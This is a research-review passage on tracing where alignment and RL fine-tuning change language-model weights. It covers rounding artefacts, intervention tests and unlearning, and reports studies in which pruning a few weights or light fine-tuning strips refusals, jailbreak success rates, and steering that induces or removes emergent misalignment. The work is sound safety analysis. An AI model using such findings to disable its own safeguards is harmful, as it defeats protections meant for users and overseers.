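Integrated gradients can also score weights, by integrating the gradient along a straight line from the base model's weights to the tuned model's. This removes the arbitrary choice of a baseline, but the scores can still mislead when weights interact. Take the two-weight network f = b · a · x with x = 1, and suppose that training raises both a and b from 1 to 2. The output rises from 1 to 4, and each weight gets a score of 1.5, so the scores correctly sum to the total change of 3. But raising only one weight in the base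 model adds 1, and restoring one weight to its old value in the tuned model removes 2, so the scores predict neither effect.

Weight maps also lack a safeguard that many input maps have. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes implementation invariance, which requires two models that compute the same function to receive the same input scores. The two-weight network computes 2x both when a = 10 and b = 0.2 and when a = 20 and b = 0.1, so an invariant method gives both versions the same input map. But the gradient on b is twice as large in the second version, so a weight map can differ between networks that behave identically on every input. Invariant input maps avoid this problem, but they can't show where in the network a change lies.

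The most important difference is the choice of null model. A network with random weights can't write a sentence, so almost any finding about a tuned model would pass this comparison. Chaudhury's control was similarly easy to beat, because random noise looks nothing like the output of a working layer. A better control is another tuned model that should lack the behaviour of interest but is otherwise as similar as possible.

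For example, in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers that reason about the consequences of a request, and used token attribution to help explain why this made the model safer. For comparison, they trained the same model on ordinary safety reasoning about the same prompts, and on those answers with the reasoning deleted.

| Training | Harmful requests fulfilled (Sorry-bench) | Harmless but sensitive-sounding requests fulfilled (XSTest) |
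|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 65.6% |
| Reasoning about consequences | 18.6% | 70.6% |
| Ordinary safety reasoning | 22.1% | 68.4% |
| Answers without reasoning | 19.3% | 68.7% |

Most of the drop in harmful answers occurred without any training on consequences. A map that compared only the first two models would mix the effect of consequence reasoning with the effects of safety training in general. The controls aren't perfectly matched either, because a different model wrote the consequence-based answers. Reasoning about consequences made more difference in Mistral-7B. Training on answers alone cut the share of harmless requests it fulfilled from 70.7 to 41.9 percent, while training on the consequence data cut it only to 67.9 percent.

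### Matching controls

For a claim about where alignment training acted, four controls would address the main alternative explanations.

| Control | What stays the same | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning on neutral data, such as gardening advice | Base model, amount and length of text, optimizer, learning rate and trainable matrices | Whether any fine-tuning would change the same parts |
| Shuffling the preference labels | All of the above, and the responses themselves | Whether the map reflects what people preferred or merely the topic and wording |
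| Training with several random seeds | Everything except chance events, such as the order of examples | Whether the map recurs |
| Ranking by gradient size alone | Model and training data | Whether the behaviour being traced affects the ranking |

The neutral run has to match these settings closely, or the comparison will also measure the effects of differences in them. Even the length of the answers matters, as Rao and colleagues found when they tried to reverse misalignment.

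Training with DPO on shuffled preference labels may change a model less overall than training on the real labels. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses reverses a pair's gradient at the start of training, so the pairs in a shuffled dataset partly cancel out. Researchers should therefore compare which parts of the model changed as well as how much. If the control model trains long enough to memorize the shuffled labels, as the image classifiers did in the 2018 sanity checks, some of its changes will come from memorization.

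The number of control runs, each with a different seed, limits how strong the statistical evidence can be. Under the formula from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, three control runs can't give a p-value below 0.25, and reaching 0.05 takes 19. Running 19 is feasible for small LoRA adapters but takes a lot of compute for full fine-tuning of a large model. The paper suggests null models that need no retraining, such as randomly rotating the activations at one layer. These null models can test whether a probe or circuit depends on the network's learned structure, but not whether alignment training produced that structure.

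The control for gradient size is the easiest to overlook. A layer with large gradients may rank first for every behaviour, and the same concern applies to attributing RL behaviour to data. If ranking layers by gradient size alone gives nearly the same order, the attribution method has added little. A layer that passes all four controls still needs to be tested by intervention, and it may not be the best place to edit the behaviour.

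## Does an unchanged weight mean that no training signal arrived?

The simplest map of where training acted is the difference between the tuned and the base weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, found that most entries of this difference were zero in many models, and concluded that RL never touches most of the weights. Later measurements confirmed that many weights end up with the value they started with, but not that training had no effect on them, so a zero difference alone is not a good reason to exclude a weight from study.

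### The case for a small subnetwork

Mukherjee and colleagues compared public models from before and after RL or preference optimization and measured update sparsity, the share of weights with the same value in both. Across ten pairs of models, sparsity ranged from 68.5 percent, for a mathematics model trained with GRPO, to 96.0 percent, for a model trained with KTO. SFT left only 6 to 15 percent of weights unchanged. Short training did not seem to explain the high sparsity, since 86.0 percent of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps of RL.

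RL seemed to change a small set of weights scattered through the whole network. Nearly every matrix had a similar share of changed weights, except in the normalization layers, which hardly changed. The weight differences also had nearly full rank, at 99.2 to 99.8 percent of the maximum in the four models tested.

To test whether updating only the weights that had changed was enough, the researchers trained again from the same starting point, with the same data and settings, but blocked the gradient on every weight that the first run had left unchanged. The new models did slightly better than the fully trained ones. With DPO, the new model averaged 41.9 percent on five reasoning tests, compared with 40.3 percent for full training. With PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps, the new model scored 72.2 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 69.8 percent for full training.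 The weights of the two runs matched at 94.0 percent of positions with DPO and 90.5 percent with PRIME.

Much of that match was guaranteed, because the blocked weights could not move in the second run and had not moved in the first. If the first DPO run was about as sparse as the released DPO model of the same family (81.4 percent), only about two thirds of the weights that were free to move ended up at matching values. All the weights matched within a tolerance of 0.0001. But at the learning rate of 0.0000005, a weight needs about 200 full-sized steps in one direction to change that much, so the untuned model might have come close to passing the same test. The experiment also had no control run that trained an equal number of randomly chosen weights.

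Mukherjee and colleagues classified 20 percent of the weights in the PRIME run as consistently updated, 8 percent as having updates that cancelled out, and 72 percent as never updated. They inferred these shares from 21 saved copies of the model, not from a record of the gradients. If a weight has the same value in every copy, no update was large enough to change the saved number, but the gradient may still have been nonzero.

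### How rounding hides an update

Most of these models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with about three significant decimal digits. It has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next, so the gaps grow with the size of the number. For a weight of 0.03125 (1/32), the gap to the next value up is 0.03125/128, or about 0.000244. Computers round to the nearest value, so the stored weight rises only after a change of more than half that gap, or about 0.000122.

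Under Adam, one step typically moves a weight by about the learning rate, and 0.000003 is a common choice for RL. Forty steps in the same direction add 0.00012, but the stored value stays at 0.03125. The forty-first step brings the total to 0.000123, and the stored value jumps to the next value the format can represent. The table shows how strongly the number of steps needed depends on the size of the weight and of the step.

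| Weight | Change needed to raise the stored value | Steps of 0.000003 | Steps of 0.00003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00098 | 0.0000038 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.0078 | 0.000031 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.03125 | 0.000122 | 41 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.00098 | 326 | 33 |

Whether small steps add up depends on the training software. Usually the optimizer accumulates them in a 32-bit master copy of every weight, and the model computes with a bfloat16 version of that copy. If the software keeps only the bfloat16 version, each small step is rounded away immediately, and even a thousand of them would leave the weight unchanged. Altaf (2026) describes making this mistake in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*. In a first round of fine-tuning runs with bfloat16 weights, 77 to 98 percent of the weights never changed. In the runs that replaced them, which used 32-bit weights, at most about one weight in 100,000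 stayed the same.

### A stricter test of equality

Mukherjee and colleagues had also counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. A fixed tolerance doesn't suit bfloat16, because the gaps between its values are narrower for smaller numbers. Near 0.001 the gap is only 0.0000076, so a weight could move to the next value and still count as unchanged. In a more extreme example from Hanqing Zhu and colleagues' *The Path Not Taken*, a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 crosses 134 gaps and still counts as unchanged. Since both models in each pair were already in bfloat16, this error could only make the changes from training look sparser than they were.

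The appendix to the original study shows how much the tolerance mattered. Lowering it to 0.00000001 makes the test almost one of exact equality.

| Tuned model | Unchanged at tolerance 0.00001 | Unchanged at tolerance 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Math 7B (GRPO) | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Tulu 3 8B (DPO) | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Eurus 7B (KTO) | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B (PPO) | 80.8% | 52.5% |
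| Mistral 7B Base (SimPO) | 91.4% | 62.6% |

The tolerance therefore inflated some figures considerably, but it did not create the pattern, because at least half the weights in each of the twelve models in the appendix were unchanged even under the strictest test.

Hanqing Zhu and colleagues replaced the fixed tolerance with a relative one, counting a weight as unchanged if its values before and after training differ by no more than 0.1 percent of the larger. Neighbouring bfloat16 values always differ by more than 0.39 percent, so only identical values pass. On a newer set of models, they found that RL left 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged, while SFT left 0.6 to 18.8 percent unchanged. The lowest RL figures came from a model with 1.5 billion weights that was trained for an unusually long time on mathematics, code, logic puzzles and other tasks. The new test explains only part of the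 lower range, because the two studies examined different models.

The gap between RL and SFT remained after the correction, but further tests undermined the explanation for it. When Hanqing Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in RL so that more steps would exceed the rounding threshold, most of the sparsity disappeared. A higher rate also changes what the model learns, so this test alone isn't decisive. They cite a cleaner test by Shenfeld and colleagues, who kept the weights in 32 bits and found that the sparsity mostly disappeared, with no gain in performance.

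### Gradients reach almost every weight

The direct measurements came from engineers working on how to transfer weights between machines. Large RL systems train a model on one group of machines and sample its responses on another, so they must repeatedly send the new weights from the first group to the second. If few stored values change, the system can send only those.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five open models with GRPO on mathematics problems for 400 steps. At each step, about 99 percent of the weights had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99 percent of the bfloat16 values stayed the same, mostly because the weights were large relative to the updates. An update must exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight to change its stored value, so an update of 0.000003 is too small for most weights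 above 0.00077, and 95 to 98 percent of the weights in these models were larger than that.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, compared the 32-bit master copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B's weights with the bfloat16 copy under five RL set-ups, including one with the model acting as an agent. In every set-up, more than 99.4 percent of the 32-bit weights changed per step, but only 0.6 to 0.7 percent of the bfloat16 values did. They also measured what the same GRPO training would look like in other formats.

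| Number format | Weights that change per step |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.46% |
| FP16, with finer gaps than bfloat16 | 2.43% |
| bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| FP8, with coarser gaps | 0.07% |

The same training run can therefore appear to change almost all of a model's weights or almost none, depending on the number format used to inspect them. Even in bfloat16, where few weights appear to change, 94 to 95 percent of the model's weight arrays had at least one changed value in a given step. *AuroraRL* (2026) found the same pattern in Qwen3-4B, where one update changed 1.12 percent of the weights, but these were spread across almost every array.

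These figures describe single steps, whereas the earlier ones compare the start and end of training. Over a long run, small updates accumulate in the master copy, so more weights change value. *Sparsity Curse* found that sparsity kept falling during PPO training in models with one and four billion weights, but in the PRIME run it levelled off at around 80 percent.

Levelling off is possible because steps can cancel. Suppose a weight of 0.03125 takes 400 steps of 0.000003, of which 220 go up and 180 go down. The net movement is 40 steps up, one short of the threshold, so the stored value is unchanged after 400 updates. If all 400 had gone up, the total of 0.0012 would have moved the weight about five gaps. An unchanged value after a long run is therefore some evidence that the updates did not push consistently in one direction. It limits the net movement, but it doesn't show whether the weight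 had no gradient or a gradient that kept changing sign.

Cancellation may also help explain why SFT updates look so much denser than RL updates. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured how closely each new gradient's direction matched the running average of earlier gradients. The cosine similarity was 0.997 in SFT and −0.007 in RL, so successive RL gradients pointed in almost unrelated directions. SFT also tends to use higher learning rates. The original comparison relied largely on public models and did not separate the effects of cancellation or learning rate from those of the training objective.

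The same 2026 study found that the number of changed weights can differ by a factor of hundreds depending on the optimizer. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on mathematics twice with the same data and reward, once with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, and once with plain gradient descent. AdamW changed 8.7 percent of the weights and plain gradient descent about 0.01 percent, but average scores on six tests were nearly equal, at 69.5 and 70.0 percent. Plain gradient descent takes tiny steps wherever the gradient is tiny, and the researchers attribute part of the extra sparsity to this.

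### Why the change looks scattered and full-rank

Rounding can also turn a simple update into a complicated one. Consider a matrix with two small and two larger weights, to which training adds 0.0001 everywhere:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.0078125 | 0.03125 |
| Row 2 | 0.03125 | 0.0078125 |

The true update has rank one because its two rows are the same, and it changes every weight. In bfloat16, the larger weights need a change of more than 0.000122 to move to another value, so they stay the same. The smaller ones move to the nearest available value, which is 0.000122 higher. The stored difference is then 0.000122 on the diagonal and zero elsewhere, so half the weights are unchanged and the rank is two, the maximum. Mukherjee and colleagues also reported differences that were sparse and nearly full-rank.

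A count of directions in the stored difference cannot rule out a much simpler underlying update, though the real updates need not have had rank one. Altaf examined the published stages of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model. In the DPO stage, 39 percent of the weight differences were exactly zero, and only 13 percent of the update's directions were stronger than rounding error alone could produce. In the RL stage, the figures were 52 percent and 3 percent. A count of directions would still put both updates above 90 percent of full rank. Random matrices of the same shape score about 99 percent on that count, so a high value is weak evidence about how training works.

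### Why the same positions change

The visible changes do not fall at random, although one might expect them to if rounding were the whole explanation. Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO twice with different random seeds, and about 60 percent of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37 percent expected by chance. A PRIME run on different data changed 59 percent of the weights that a DPO run had changed, compared with 23 percent expected by chance.

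Hanqing Zhu and colleagues compared five RL models trained from the same starting model with different data and algorithms. They measured the Jaccard overlap between runs, which is the number of weights that changed in both runs divided by the number that changed in at least one. For the query matrix in the thirteenth block of layers, the average overlap was 0.58, against 0.43 by chance. If each run changed 60 percent of the weights, an overlap of 0.58 would mean that 73 percent of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 60 percent by chance.

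To explain the pattern, Hanqing Zhu and colleagues propose three "gates". The first is closeness to the old model, since RL trains on responses the model already tends to give and each step alters its output probabilities only slightly. For a small change Δ in the weights, the shift in output probabilities is approximately

KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the probabilities respond to each direction of change. If KL is at most K and F is at least μ in every direction, the size of Δ is at most √(2K/μ). With K = 0.0002, this limit is 0.02 when μ is 1 but 0.2 when μ is 0.01. In a network where some directions barely affect the output, the limit may be too loose to explain much.

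There is better evidence that RL keeps a model's outputs close to the base model's. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two RL-tuned versions on competition mathematics. Next-token probabilities were almost identical at more than 83 percent of positions for one version and more than 98 percent for the other, while SFT shifted them much more widely. But many weights could still have changed, even with so few changes in output.

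The second gate is the geometry of the pretrained weights. On this account, small steps avoid each matrix's principal directions, the ones with the largest singular values, and follow directions that disturb the model less. Hanqing Zhu and colleagues found that, compared with chance, RL changed fewer of the weights that contribute most to the principal directions and more of the smallest weights. Rounding would produce the same result, though, because a smaller change is enough to alter the stored value of a small weight. They also found that RL barely rotated the principal directions, while SFT rotated them more.

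To test the role of geometry, the researchers changed the weights in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. They rotated the values inside the attention heads and applied a cancelling rotation to the output matrix. In one of the layers, they also reordered the heads. They then ran RL and compared the positions of the changed weights with those from an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance level in the altered layers and stayed high in the others. The researchers consider this strong causal evidence for the second gate. The result shows that the positions depend on how the weights are arranged, not only on the function the model computes. But a rotation also changes the size of each weight, and reordering heads moves weights to new positions, so the overlap would probably have fallen under other explanations too.

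Rounding is the third gate, and Hanqing Zhu and colleagues describe it as an amplifier of the bias rather than its cause, but it may also cause some of the bias. For example, if half the weights were small and changed in 90 percent of runs, while the other half were large and changed in 30 percent, two otherwise unrelated runs would each change 60 percent of the weights. Their Jaccard overlap would be 0.60, slightly more than the 0.58 observed. The chance figures in both studies treat all weights as equally likely to change. A fairer baseline would match weights by size, which would show how much of the overlap is left for geometry to explain.

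### What the positions reveal about the objective

Two members of the original team have since proposed a reason for the concentration that does not require zero gradients. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, score each weight w by its own entry in the Fisher matrix:

F = E[(∂ log π(y|x) / ∂w)²]

averaged over the model's own responses. The score involves no reward. For RL, they prove that a weight's expected gradient is at most

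√(variance of the reward) × √F

If half the responses earn a reward of 1 and half earn 0, the first factor is 0.5. A weight with F = 0.0001 then has a gradient of at most 0.005, whatever the reward is for.

They computed these scores for Qwen3-1.7B-Base before training it on mathematics. The top 1 percent of weights by Fisher score included 47.4 percent of the top 1 percent by gradient size, compared with 1 percent expected by chance. Training only the top 5 percent and freezing the rest recovered 98.8 percent of the improvement from full training, and training only the top 0.1 percent recovered 85.2 percent. Training random sets of weights of the same size did much worse, a control that the first subnetwork study lacked.

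The bound explains why many gradients are small better than it explains why stored weights stay the same, because Adam can move a weight with a small but steady gradient as far as one with a large gradient. Still, researchers can use the result to predict much of where RL's gradients will be largest from the starting model and the prompts, before choosing what to reward.

The sign of each change may be more informative about the objective than its position. Altaf trained one model with DPO on real preferences and again with half the labels swapped at random, and the main directions of the two updates overlapped as much as those of two real runs. A comparison that kept the signs did distinguish them, with a cosine similarity of 0.084 between the real runs and 0.040 between a real run and the swapped-label run.

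A list of changed positions is still useful to someone inspecting a released bfloat16 model. Weights with identical stored values do the same arithmetic as before, so any new behaviour must come from the weights that changed. But which positions change depends on the starting weights, the optimizer and the number format as well as the training objective. If training for honesty and training for mathematics changed many of the same positions, the overlap would not show that they changed the same mechanism. A developer who kept the 32-bit master weights could compare the size and sign of every change, but an outsider with only the released files cannot.

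Most of the corrected measurements come from models rewarded for right answers in mathematics and code. Hanqing Zhu and colleagues also examined six agent models and two models tuned with DPO and SimPO to follow instructions, and found similarly small rotations of the principal directions. None of these studies isolates training to refuse harmful requests or to be honest. The rounding arithmetic also applies to such training, because it depends only on the sizes of the weights and steps and on the number format. Researchers would have to measure whether safety training changes the same positions, preferably with a baseline that accounts for the size of each weight.

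## Does the part that changed produce the new behaviour?

Many of the differences between a tuned model and its base model may have nothing to do with the behaviour of interest. To find the ones that produce it, researchers have to change part of a model and see how its behaviour changes. Retraining only the weights that changed the first time, as Mukherjee and colleagues did, shows that a model can learn the behaviour again through those weights, but not which of them the finished model relies on.

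### Four interventions and how they mislead

| Intervention | What a positive result supports |
|---|---|
| Move tuned weights or activations into the base model | The part is sufficient to produce the behaviour there |
| Put base values back into the tuned model | The part is necessary to keep the behaviour |
| Multiply the weight difference by a number α | The behaviour depends on the change as a whole |
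| Steer, by adding a direction to the residual stream | The direction can control the behaviour |

Ablating a part of the tuned model is a cruder test of necessity than restoring its base values.

Backup components can hide an effect in most of these tests. Restoring one part of the tuned model may change nothing because another part compensates. In the base model, later layers may cancel the effect of a transplanted part or a weak steering vector. Scaling the whole weight difference changes every altered part at once, so no altered part is left to compensate, but it can't show where the effect comes from.

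Interventions can also put a model into a state that neither training nor ordinary use would produce. A transplanted layer receives input from layers that training never adjusted to it, so a transplant may fail only because the layers are mismatched. Scaling has a similar problem. Take the two-weight network f = b · a · x with x = 1, and suppose training raises both weights from 1 to 2.

| α | Value of a and b | Output | Output if the effect were linear |
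|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −1 | 1 | −5 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 (base model) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 (tuned model) | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 7 |

Subtracting the difference twice gives the base model's output here, rather than the strong opposite of the trained behaviour that one might expect. Steering can make almost any model behave strangely if the push is large enough, so researchers need to compare the chosen direction with random ones and check that the model still writes coherently.

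### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

In 2023, research on editing facts gave the first clear warning that the place where a model carries information may not be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. It adds noise to the subject of a prompt, so that the model can no longer complete it, and then restores the original activations a few layers at a time:

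tracing effect = (P after restoring − P with noise) / (P without noise − P with noise)

where P is the probability of the right answer. When the prompt asks which city the Space Needle is in, noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some layers brought it back to 0.5, their tracing effect would be 0.54.

Hase and colleagues then used ROME, which makes a rank-one change to one MLP matrix, to make the model give a chosen false answer. If the best place to edit a fact is where the model stores it, edits should work better at layers with larger tracing effects. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to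 94.8 percent.

Part of the reason is that ROME's average success was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and reinforcing facts, and used three other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

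They suggest this is because each layer adds to a shared stream, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong about where information travels, only that finding where it travels is a different problem from finding where to edit. Chaudhury's finding that patching the middle layers has the largest effect is therefore not a reason to expect editing them to work best. Researchers also often confirm a location by editing it and watching the behaviour change, but this is weak evidence if edits elsewhere would have worked too.

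### Does knowing the location help a model forget?

Unlearning trains a model to lose particular knowledge, often with losses closely related to DPO, so it resembles alignment training more than ROME does. Many unlearning methods first locate the knowledge and then update only that region. If such a method fails, it may have located the wrong region. Several researchers have ruled out this explanation by planting knowledge in a known region.

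Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, taught two models facts about invented authors while updating only a random 10 percent of the MLP value vectors. They then tried to remove the facts by training either the same vectors or another random 10 percent. With one common unlearning method in Llama-3.1-8B, the score for balancing forgetting against retention averaged 0.619 when they trained the same vectors and 0.625 when they trained the others. None of the differences across four methods and both models was statistically significant. The experiment used only five random seeds, but the differences were also small.

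In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted facts in Qwen2.5-7B through either the model's own weights or a LoRA adapter. A localization score distinguished the two almost perfectly (0.981, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). But unlearning through LoRA worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, so the place where a fact was stored was the better place to intervene for only 17 of them.

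They propose choosing weights by the predicted effect of the planned update, counting forgetting in a weight's favour and damage to other knowledge against it. In a broader comparison, this method did only slightly better than choosing weights at random. Random choice did better than seven of the nine other selection methods. Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues had found something similar when they tested three existing localization methods.

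Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence on the other side in *LACUNA*. They planted the personal details of invented people in models with one and seven billion weights. They divided the people into six groups and stored each group's details in its own random 5 percent of the eligible weights. After using unlearning methods to remove three groups' details, they checked whether each method had mainly changed the weights that held them. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, barely above the chance level of 0.5, although it had largely stopped the model from giving the addresses.

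An "oracle" method that was given the right weights scored 0.915, but its design practically guaranteed that score. Boglioni and colleagues also ran a more informative recovery test, in which they fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details and then asked repeatedly for the forgotten ones. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, but the best existing method was equally resistant to leaking numerical details.

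These results are compatible with those of Hwiyeong Lee and colleagues, who measured a model's outputs straight after unlearning, not whether further training could restore the knowledge. Changing the wrong weights may suppress an answer without erasing the knowledge behind it. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) also found in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* that existing methods barely alter the vectors that encode a concept, whereas ablating those vectors removes the knowledge. But the oracle in *LACUNA* used a different algorithm from the methods it was compared with. Running the oracle's algorithm on a random region of the same size would show how much of its advantage comes from the location.

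The method used to locate the knowledge may matter too. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) compared causal tracing with a search for the MLP layers that retrieve a fact. They expected edits at the retrieval stage to be more robust, because knowledge left in the residual stream could still reach the output another way.

The components a model relies on can also change during training. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked these components in two models during SFT and found large shifts, especially in attention. For arithmetic in Mistral-7B, training only the components that mattered beforehand worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training the same number of random components. Choosing the components that mattered after an earlier training run did help, but finding them requires training the model once first.

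The exception was unlearning biological knowledge, which depends mostly on MLPs, where the components shifted less. Even there, the advantage over random components was small (forgetting scores of 0.736 and 0.716).

Updating fewer weights can help regardless of which weights they are, so a test of a localized method needs a control that updates a random region of the same size. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) uses patching to choose which modules to edit when removing hazardous knowledge. It mainly compares its method with methods that update the whole model or intervene on the model's representations, which does not show how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right region rather than from updating fewer weights.

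The success of unlearning may also depend on how much the unwanted knowledge overlaps with the model's other knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied the model while keeping the data and algorithms the same. Unlearning caused less collateral damage in models with more separate representations.

### Weights that refusal depends on

The study that did most to popularize the idea of a small safety region used pruning, which sets weights to zero. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, scored each weight w in two Llama 2 chat models by

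score = |w × ∂L/∂w|

which estimates how much the loss would change if w were zero. They computed one set of scores on refusals of harmful requests and another on ordinary instructions, then selected the weights that ranked high on the first but not on the second.

In the seven-billion-weight model, deleting fewer than 3 percent of the weights raised the success rate of harmful requests from near zero to over 90 percent. Average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50 percent, compared with 58 percent before. The accuracy scores were essential for telling a loss of refusals from general damage to the model. Deleting the weights that ranked highest for refusal alone also stopped the model from refusing, but accuracy fell to about 35 percent. Removing a few directions instead of individual weights gave similar results.

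This is good evidence that the models needed these weights to refuse. But Wei and colleagues examined only finished chat models, so the weights, like the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found, may have had their role before safety training.

They also tested whether freezing the weights most important for safety would preserve refusals during fine-tuning, since fine-tuning a chat model on even a few harmless examples can weaken its safety training. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests afterwards.

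| Share of weights frozen | After 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights. A change in earlier layers could also stop the frozen weights from receiving the input that activates them, much as DPO bypassed the toxic neurons in GPT-2. In both cases, training can remove a behaviour without changing a part that is necessary for it.

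Later papers differ on whether safety has its own region. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compared the main directions of weight updates from harmful and helpful fine-tuning. The two sets overlapped strongly, and the paper found no evidence of a separate safety subspace. A defence that filters out the harmful directions would therefore also suppress useful learning.

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained LoRA adapters only on refusals of harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of one set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass safety training) fell from 18.3 to 0.45 percent, while the model's score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 54.5 to 53.5 percent. They attribute this to the update being largely orthogonal to the main directions of the original weights.

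Both findings could be true, because Mou and colleagues compared a safety update with the original weights, whereas *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* compared updates with one another. Suppose the original weights act mainly along two axes, and safety and coding fine-tuning both use a third. The safety update would be orthogonal to the original weights but overlap completely with the coding update. Near-orthogonality should also be compared with chance, since two unrelated sets of a few dozen directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would barely overlap. However, Mou and colleagues found that safety updates were more orthogonal to the original weights than updates from training on code or finance.

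### Adding and subtracting weight differences

Weight differences can steer a model too. In contrastive weight steering, researchers fine-tune the same model twice, once on answers that show a trait and once on answers that show its opposite. They then subtract one set of tuned weights from the other:

w = θ₊ − θ₋

Changes common to both runs, such as learning the format of the answers, should largely cancel. Adding a multiple of w to a related model strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens it. In tests of sycophancy on questions unlike those used in training, adding or subtracting w was more effective than activation steering at changing the content of answers and not just their tone. It was also better than activation steering at countering sycophancy that a model had learned from arithmetic problems in which the user was always right.

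The same vector can help show what another training run did. Researchers computed the cosine similarity between a vector for "evil" behaviour and the weight differences from other fine-tuning runs. With a few exceptions, the similarity distinguished runs on data that cause emergent misalignment from control runs, without needing a prompt that made the model misbehave. This is more direct evidence of what training changed than steering is, because it measures the direction in which training moved the weights. It is still only a correlation, and because the vector covers every matrix the researchers trained, it doesn't identify a particular part of the network.

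### Steering persona features

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tested individual features found by comparing models. They tuned four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and a matching copy of each on good advice from the same field. Comparing the two copies removes most changes that come from learning the subject. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 200 features whose average activation had risen most in each field. From the features that had risen or fallen most, they chose about 30 per model whose descriptions, such as sarcasm, manipulation or requests to bypass restrictions, suggested a link to misalignment.

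They then steered the original models along each chosen feature and counted misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions. The steering results in the table include only strengths at which at most 10 percent of answers were incoherent, a limit that was not applied to the fine-tuning results.

| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
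|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The feature behind the 62 percent figure normally responds to attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. Steering also reduced misalignment. Strengthening a feature linked to the assistant's identity lowered the rate from 22.9 to 1.7 percent in a tuned Llama, and weakening a feature for megalomaniacal declarations lowered it to close to 1 percent in the tuned Gemma 2 models. Models tuned on security advice were harder to repair.

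For the three smaller models, Vetter and colleagues also steered 50 random features from the same lists of 200. The highest misalignment rate for a random feature averaged 0.2 percent or less, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 percent for the chosen features, so steering a random feature that training had changed produced little or no misalignment. They don't report this comparison for Gemma 3 27B, the model with the most striking result.

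The amount a feature changed during training did not predict how well steering along it worked. The features that were best at causing misalignment were also not reliably the best at removing it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the features strongest at causing it failed to repair the tuned models across all three fields. A feature for the assistant's identity can suppress misalignment from many sources, so suppressing misalignment with it doesn't show that losing the feature caused the problem.

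Vetter and colleagues chose the steering strength that produced the most misalignment within the limit on incoherence, which could have been far larger than the shift training produced. This fairly tests whether a feature can control the behaviour. Testing whether training produced the behaviour through that feature would require shifting it in the base model only as far as training did, then restoring its original level in the tuned model. Yang and colleagues did the first half of this with GPT2's toxic neurons and found that these neurons explained only a minor part of DPO's effect.

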